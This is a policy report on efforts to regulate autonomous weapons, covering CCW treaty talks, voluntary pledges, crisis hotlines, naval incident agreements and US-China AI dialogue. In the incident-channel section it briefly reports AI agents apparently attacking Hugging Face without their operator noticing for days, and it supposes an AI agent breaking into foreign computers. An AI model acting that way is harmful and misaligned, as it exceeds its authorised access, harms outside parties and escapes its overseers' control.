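In September, the group narrowed the text from international law to humanitarian law. This removed the text's clearest link to the rules on starting wars, because the United Nations Charter, which governs when a state may use force at all, is part of international law but not humanitarian law.

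### The review conference

The parties began meeting on Monday 16 November to decide what to do with the text. A dispute over observers' rights stalled the opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The Turkish outlet Anews reports that procedural disagreements also prevented the conference from reviewing how states implement the convention.

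Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty and finishing them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. About a dozen states supported that deadline, and a clear majority backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

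Much of the bargaining took place in private. The most detailed public account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. It describes how the task proposed for the coming years changed during the week.

| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
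| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument |

Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase is almost identical to the opening of the convention's own full name, "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". He also repeats hearsay from the hallways that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia had said openly in September that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions", so the reported objection to "negotiate" fits its stated policy.

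The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). In the same report, activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that mandate named a convention from the start, whereas the Geneva draft had lost its commitment to a binding protocol by 2 a.m., when it still said "negotiate". The later loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the only description of what the instrument should contain.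 The parties have at least moved from the "possible measures" of the 2021 mandate, which also used "elaborate", to an instrument.

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to an Anews explainer, the instrument is to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and the group is to recommend its legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Any party can still object to the instrument's content, the recommendation on its legal form or its adoption as a protocol.

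### The case for a treaty

The Red Cross argues that existing law needs two additions. The first would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would use them, and that criminals and armed groups would acquire them.

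The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, and that use can change. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon.

The petrol station strike in Zaporizhzhia shows why both rules would be useful. If Ukrainian investigators are right, the Russian drone's software was searching for propane tanks. A ban on targeting people would not have covered the strike, although three people died, but the second rule would have, because a propane tank is not military by nature. That rule would also be easier to enforce than a general duty of care, since investigators could prove a violation from the object types in a captured drone's software, without having to establish what its operators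 expected.

Neither rule would slow a battle between machines, because nearly everything in such a battle is a military object. The second rule might even direct autonomous weapons towards missile launchers, radars and other targets that are most likely to trigger an automatic response when attacked. Preventing that would also require the limits on area and number of attacks.

Austria argues more broadly for legal clarity. It warned in September that many national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the remaining disagreements. A treaty would help only if its wording were clearer than that of the national policies. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is hardly more precise than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the accompanying list of measures makes it more concrete.

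Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, says delay puts civilians at risk. Early rules may fit later weapons badly, but in den Bosch said the group designed its definition to last. The definition is based on capability, so it does not depend on any particular kind of AI.

### The case against a commitment

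Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further preventive restrictions. It adds that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how its forces exercise control. Russia is partly right, since firing at a propane tank in a civilian petrol station may already be a war crime, and a new treaty would not stop a commander who ignores existing ones. But the Red Cross proposals would still allow autonomous weapons against military equipment in open areas, where the claim that they spare civilians is strongest. And if each state decides what control means, a drone that nobody can contact after launch could meet Russia's standard.

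Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and it opposes using the expert group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and it does not want to become bound by those rules in some other way. It also insists that the text should not restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data.

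Turkey could address the first worry by staying out of a new protocol, as the convention allows, though other states might later claim that the rules had become customary law, binding on every state. Its concern about research does conflict with the Red Cross's proposed ban, which covers development as well as use. The December draft already allows states to keep code secret. It relies on each state's own legal reviews and investigations, encourages only a voluntary exchange of practices and provides for no inspections. That protects arms makers, but a treaty on these lines would do little to reassure a government that suspects its rival of secretly delegating more to machines.

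The United States has also opposed binding rules. The Associated Press attributes this to wanting more freedom to develop such weapons, and the Trump administration has objected to global governance of AI more generally. The best argument for the American position is that a treaty would constrain states that obey it and give an advantage to those that cheat. That argument is strongest against limits that would weaken a military in a fast fight, and weaker against the September text, because Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area their commander intended. Putting that requirement in a treaty would do little to weaken American forces in combat, though it would make the rule harder for a later administration to change.

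### Routes outside the convention

The General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Its December 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee's vote is preliminary, and the full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December.

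A state can support that resolution without supporting a binding treaty, because "an instrument" can be voluntary. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. The totals also cover different groups of states, since roughly a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that if the talks failed in August, states could make a formal proposal under the convention's own articles. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so Russia would probably claim a veto there too.

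Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate among themselves or ask the General Assembly to start talks. Governments frustrated with the CCW went outside it to write the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. They agreed on each text less than a year and a half after the process began. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Talks started by the Assembly produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

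States could make a treaty outside the CCW that adopts both Red Cross proposals in full and sets numerical limits on how long an operation can last and how many attacks it can include. Their own forces and arms makers would have to comply. They could also forbid exports of parts to countries that refuse to join, though this would not have kept the Nvidia computers out of the Russian drones, because Nvidia is American. A flash war would most likely begin between major powers with large automated forces, and a treaty without those powers would not limit their swarms.

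## Voluntary pledges, crisis channels and unofficial talks

Governments that refuse a treaty may still accept something weaker, such as a public promise, a hotline or a rule about how close their ships may come to each other. Diplomats call many of these steps confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz explain that these measures are meant to lower risk through openness and cooperation, whereas arms control sets limits and reductions.

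The difference matters because a limit on software is very hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No similar measurement can show what a drone's software will do. Researchers are trying to work out how neural networks reach their results, but their methods don't yet produce proof that other experts would accept, let alone a rival army.

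### Three kinds of talks

In *Track 1* diplomacy, officials speak for their governments. Only they can sign an agreement, open a hotline or change a navy's orders. But they work from instructions, and governments often suspend official talks to show anger. In July 2024, for example, China halted arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

*Track 1.5* talks bring officials together with academics, retired officers or company staff. The officials usually attend in a private capacity, so they can try out an idea without committing their government to it.

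All the participants in *Track 2* talks are private experts. They can spend days on a definition or a technical problem and can keep meeting when their governments aren't talking, but they can't make promises on their governments' behalf. Many Chinese participants work for institutes close to the state, which makes them useful messengers but less independent than the term "private expert" suggests.

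When several powers are building fast weapons and none can inspect the others' software, private experts could design a check, participants in semi-official talks could find out whether the armed forces would tolerate it, and officials could then adopt it.

### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Companies and researchers also attend, but only governments endorse the final text, which is not legally binding.

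| Summit | What the text asks for | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | National principles for military AI, and human responsibility for its use | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, testing, training and steps to build confidence between states | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, and sharing information about national oversight | 35 | No | No |

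The Hague text was easy to accept because a government could cite it in favour of almost any pace of adoption. It warned that adopting AI too early could cause harm and that adopting it too late could leave a military at a disadvantage.

China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the more detailed text, and did not fully explain why. It may not have wanted to accept rules drafted largely by American allies, since it generally prefers to work through the United Nations. The United States changed course under a new president. The Trump administration's dislike of global AI governance probably explains why the country is missing from the A Coruña list, though its relations with the European hosts were also poor.

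At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. In the game described earlier, a promise alone helps only when the machines are unreliable and each state believes the other will keep its word.

### The American declaration and the UN resolutions

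At the Hague summit, the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A revised version followed in November 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China, Russia and India had not. China has not explained its decision in detail, but joining would have meant accepting a standard written by the United States.

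The declaration lists ten measures. States should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, reduce unintended bias, and build systems using methods that auditors can examine. They should also define each system's uses, test it throughout its life, train its users to recognise its limits and the danger of automation bias, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped this from the final version.

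Most of these measures concern what armies do in their own laboratories and classrooms, where rivals can't see them, so a wrong report about an enemy's training would be hard to disprove. The measures also leave each government to judge itself, which guarantees little, as the United States' record shows. More than two years after the revised declaration asked for training against automation bias, some American staff in the Iran campaign expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

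Every UN member state can take part in the General Assembly's discussions of military AI. In December 2024 the assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking the secretary-general to collect states' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The 2025 resolution went a little further by calling for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026, and the United States voted against it.

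The United States and China have found it easier to agree on civilian AI. In 2024 each supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution, the American one on safe AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it. Both resolutions expressly exclude military uses.

### How the American and Soviet navies reduced collisions

A much older agreement shows how rivals can lower the risk of an accident without trusting each other. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews regularly followed, blocked and buzzed each other. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

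The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It does not restrict the number of ships, their weapons or the waters they may use. It regulates how they behave when they meet:

- Ships must keep well clear of each other to avoid a collision, and a ship watching another must not get in its way.
- Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in a mock attack. Pilots may not practise attacks on them or perform aerobatics over them.
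- Ships use agreed signals to show what they are doing, such as launching aircraft.
- Each side gives several days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and officers meet every year to review them.

At the annual meeting, naval officers could complain about close passes without turning each one into a diplomatic crisis. Everything the agreement regulates happens in plain view, so they could bring photographs and logs showing whether a ship had turned away, and did not need to know what orders its captain had received.

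According to a commonly repeated count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to around 40 soon after the agreement. The improvement was probably real, but relations between the two countries also warmed in those years, so the agreement doesn't explain all of it. The agreement also could not settle legal disputes. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The United States said its ships had a right to pass, and the two governments agreed on an interpretation of that right the following year.

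### An incidents agreement for machines

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. The old rules depend on a captain's common sense, but someone has to work out in advance what a machine should do.

One measure is to *signal the machine's mode* with a light, flag or radio message that shows whether it is operating autonomously. Similarly, a ship that cannot manoeuvre freely already shows red, white and red lights, one above another, so that others know not to expect it to give way. A crew that received a signal for autonomy would know that radioing the vessel may achieve nothing. But a navy might lie, or prefer to hide which of its boats have lost their link. The other side could check by calling the boat and timing the reply, though software that speaks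 might pass this test.

Rules on keeping distance would need to be more exact than the 1972 rules. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance then, but the Americans resisted because it would have hindered their surveillance. Captains could work with "well clear", but programmers have to turn it into a number. If two navies choose different numbers, one boat may be programmed to rely on a turn that the other doesn't make.

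States could also declare no-go areas for autonomous weapons, such as the approaches to a submarine base, and give notice of exercises in which machines will behave unusually. A hotline would let people explain an incident afterwards. Other states can observe most of this conduct with radar and cameras, so the agreement would reduce the need to verify software. Compliance in peacetime would not show how a machine would behave once a war began.

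### A collision between two uncrewed boats

Suppose two rival navies each send an armed, uncrewed boat to patrol near a disputed reef. The boats approach head-on at 20 knots each, closing the distance by about 1.2 kilometres a minute. The times after the collision are invented, but they include time for people to notice, check and pass on a report.

| Time | What happens | Which measure could help |
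|---|---|---|
| Three days before | One navy plans an exercise near the reef | Notification, or a no-go area around the reef |
| 10 minutes before | The boats detect each other, 12.3 km apart | Mode signals show that neither has a crew |
| 5 minutes before | They are 6.2 km apart on converging courses | The two operators talk by radio |
| 2 minutes before | They are 2.5 km apart, and each waits for the other to turn | A rule about distance makes both turn right |
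| 30 seconds before | They are 620 m apart, and one turns left into the other's path | Hardly any |
| Collision | Both boats are damaged | None |
| 10 seconds after | One boat's software classes the blow as an attack and fires | A rule that a collision alone never permits automatic fire |
| 10 minutes after | Both operators report an attack to their headquarters | A direct line between regional commanders |
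| 45 minutes after | Both capitals have conflicting accounts | A hotline between the governments |

The notice and the no-go area work best because they take effect days before anyone has to react. But they would fail most often in a dispute, since a navy that patrols a reef to show that it owns the water is unlikely to agree to stay away.

The distance rule has to allow for speed. If an operator needs 40 seconds to understand a warning and send a command, and the boat needs another 20 to turn clear, two boats approaching head-on at 20 knots each must start this process at least 1.2 kilometres apart. At 40 knots each, they would need 2.5 kilometres. A rule that boats must turn when they are two minutes from a possible collision would suit both cases better than a fixed distance.

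A hotline call would come too late for the boats. If each navy had other armed machines nearby and they exchanged one strike every 30 seconds, there would be 90 strikes before the two governments spoke. In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala warns of conflicts that unfold faster than a diplomat can pick up a telephone. He also describes a loop in which one side's software predicts an attack and raises its forces' readiness, and the other side's software takes this as a sign that an attack is coming. He recommends adding validation steps to slow such systems, which he calls deliberate "friction", and limiting how quickly they can retrain themselves without human oversight.

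Past incidents suggest that reaching the right person can take longer than 45 minutes. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft on 1 April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone senior in Beijing. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

A slow crisis call can still come soon enough if no weapons are firing automatically in the meantime. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an uncrewed American MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and the Americans brought the drone down in the water. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke the next day, and the delay did no harm because nothing had fired automatically. It may also have helped that the drone had no crew. In June 2019 Donald Trump called off air strikes on Iran after it shot down an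 American drone, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of the drone.

### The AI-incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

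ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost the same. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place in November. Both said that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that the channel was for "incidents", a term neither defined.

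Trump sounded less eager than Xi. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said at the White House that AI should always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

The channel is still little more than an intention. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

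American experts mostly expect the channel to deal with civilian accidents and cyberattacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might trigger a notice. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks and thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

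The threshold would be hard to set. If it is low, the duty officers may receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully. If it is high, a government must first establish that an incident is serious, which takes time, and may be reluctant to admit that it is. The channel also depends on someone noticing the incident. In July, OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

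Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel was for warning of serious incidents involving "SI models". The collision between our two boats might not qualify, because their steering software may have little in common with a chatbot and the navies would probably treat it as a military matter. The two militaries have older arrangements for ships and aircraft, but both governments would have to say explicitly whether the new channel also covers autonomous weapons.

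### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the two governments counted that meeting as the exchange due that month or held a separate session.

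The next day Bessent announced a larger result, an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it to the American channel CNBC in several ways that differ in meaning.

Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would rule out missile defences that fire automatically, which both navies want to keep. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which permits automatic decisions in minor ones. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under this wording, a president could order a war and then leave every attack in it to machines. Nearly every operation this report has described, including the first day of the Iran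 campaign, could also meet this standard.

The Chinese account is more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official news agency Xinhua. His statement is compatible with what Bessent announced but is not a pledge about military operations.

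TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The meeting lasted an hour and also dealt with trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the leaders can hardly have settled those details themselves. They may meet again in Miami in December. The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers much less, but for now it is stronger evidence of a shared position because both governments published it.

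### What unofficial talks have produced

In 2019 the Brookings Institution began unofficial, or Track 2, talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks are one of the main attempts to prevent hyperwar. John Allen, who then led Brookings and had helped to popularise the idea of hyperwar, helped to start them. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side.

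One documented result is a glossary of AI terms agreed in English and Chinese. It is useful because China's official definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is so narrow that an American and a Chinese official could both promise to avoid such weapons and mean very different things. Participants also discussed keeping AI away from nuclear command years before Biden and Xi made their statement. Those discussions may have contributed to the statement, but governments rarely reveal where their wording came from.

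Track 2 talks can also reveal how the other side thinks. In March 2024 American and Chinese scholars and former officials met in Shanghai for the first such talks on nuclear arms in five years. American participants told Reuters that the Chinese had assured them China would not threaten to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan because it was convinced it could win without them. Such assurances may help analysts, but governments can't hold each other to them.

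Respected scientists from several countries, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have also met in a wider group, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a public statement in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that it should not copy itself without human approval or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The statement does not deal with who fires a missile, and no government has to follow it.

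The best precedent for solving a verification problem comes from nuclear testing. The Reagan administration doubted that a complete test ban could be verified. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The scientists could not sign a treaty, but that summer they showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners install monitoring equipment on its soil.

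An equivalent for military AI might be a joint test of two uncrewed boats that neither navy uses in war. Engineers from both countries could agree on a distance rule, let the boats approach each other hundreds of times and publish the results, without having to see each other's code. A successful test would show that the rule can work, but not that either navy had installed it on its warships.

### More than two powers

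Linking the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine directly to one another would take 21 crisis lines, and each line needs staff, interpreters and agreed procedures. Relations among these states also differ so much that the same arrangement would hardly suit them all.

*Russia* still has the 1972 agreement with the United States and knows how such measures work, but it has shown less interest in the new pledges. The Dutch did not invite it to the Hague summit, and it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. The declaration that Xi, Vladimir Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI, as the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) shows. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin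 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

*India* has not endorsed the REAIM texts, and its most dangerous encounters are with Pakistan and China rather than the United States. It has a military hotline to Pakistan, but Pakistan complained that it received no warning when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into its territory on 9 March 2022. The missile landed within minutes, but it carried no explosive warhead and killed nobody. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. The hotline was more useful in May 2025, when senior officers agreed by telephone to stop four days of fighting in which both sides had used drones.

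*Israel* attended the Hague summit without endorsing its text, but it has relied on an arrangement with Russia to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. In September 2018, Syrian air defences responding to an Israeli raid mistakenly shot down a Russian aircraft, killing all 15 people on board. Russia said Israel had given it less than a minute's warning, but Israel disputed this. Even a working hotline can't prevent such accidents if the warning comes too late for a pilot to leave the area.

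Ukraine endorsed the Seoul text while at war with Russia. Rules made for tense peacetime encounters don't suit a naval war, since Ukraine has no reason to put lights on the drones it sends against Russian ships or to tell Russia where they will be.

Countries at war can still agree to keep some things out of the fighting. In July 2022, Turkey and the United Nations brokered a deal in which Russia and Ukraine accepted a protected route for ships carrying grain across the Black Sea. Inspectors from both countries, Turkey and the UN checked the ships, and almost 33 million tonnes of food left Ukraine before Russia withdrew from the deal a year later. A future agreement might keep autonomous weapons out of a shipping lane, with Turkey again mediating.

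Turkey also sells armed drones to dozens of countries, so restraint by the United States and China would not cover many armed drones or their users. An exporter could build a mode signal or distance rule into its products, but a buyer might remove it.

### Whether a promise without penalties can work

The most obvious objection to voluntary pledges is that states can break them when they matter most. Supporters often cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which succeeded without inspectors or penalties. But that agreement was legally binding, so its success does not show that a summit declaration would work.

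A closer comparison is the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which 21 countries around the Pacific, including the United States and China, approved in 2014. The voluntary code gives crews standard signals and phrases and advises them to keep a safe distance. American and Chinese crews have used it to communicate. But in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 41 metres of the American destroyer USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. The Chinese captain probably understood the code and came close on purpose to make the Americans leave.

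Such measures therefore do most to prevent accidents when both sides want to avoid them. They do less when a government uses danger to put pressure on its rival. They still have value, since a flash war is by definition one that neither government chose.

Hotlines have also been useful in a crisis. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson used the new Moscow hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards the ship. The Soviet Union had ships nearby and might have misread the flight. Nobody can prove that the message prevented a clash, but the aircraft took long enough to arrive that Soviet leaders had an explanation before they had to guess.

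For machines that react within seconds, a pledge would have to change their software before they meet. "Responsible use" is too vague for a programmer to implement or a rival to check. A promise that every uncrewed boat will turn right when it is two minutes from a collision, and will not fire because of a collision alone, would be just as voluntary, but sailors could record the first breach on radar and officers could present the recording at the next annual meeting.
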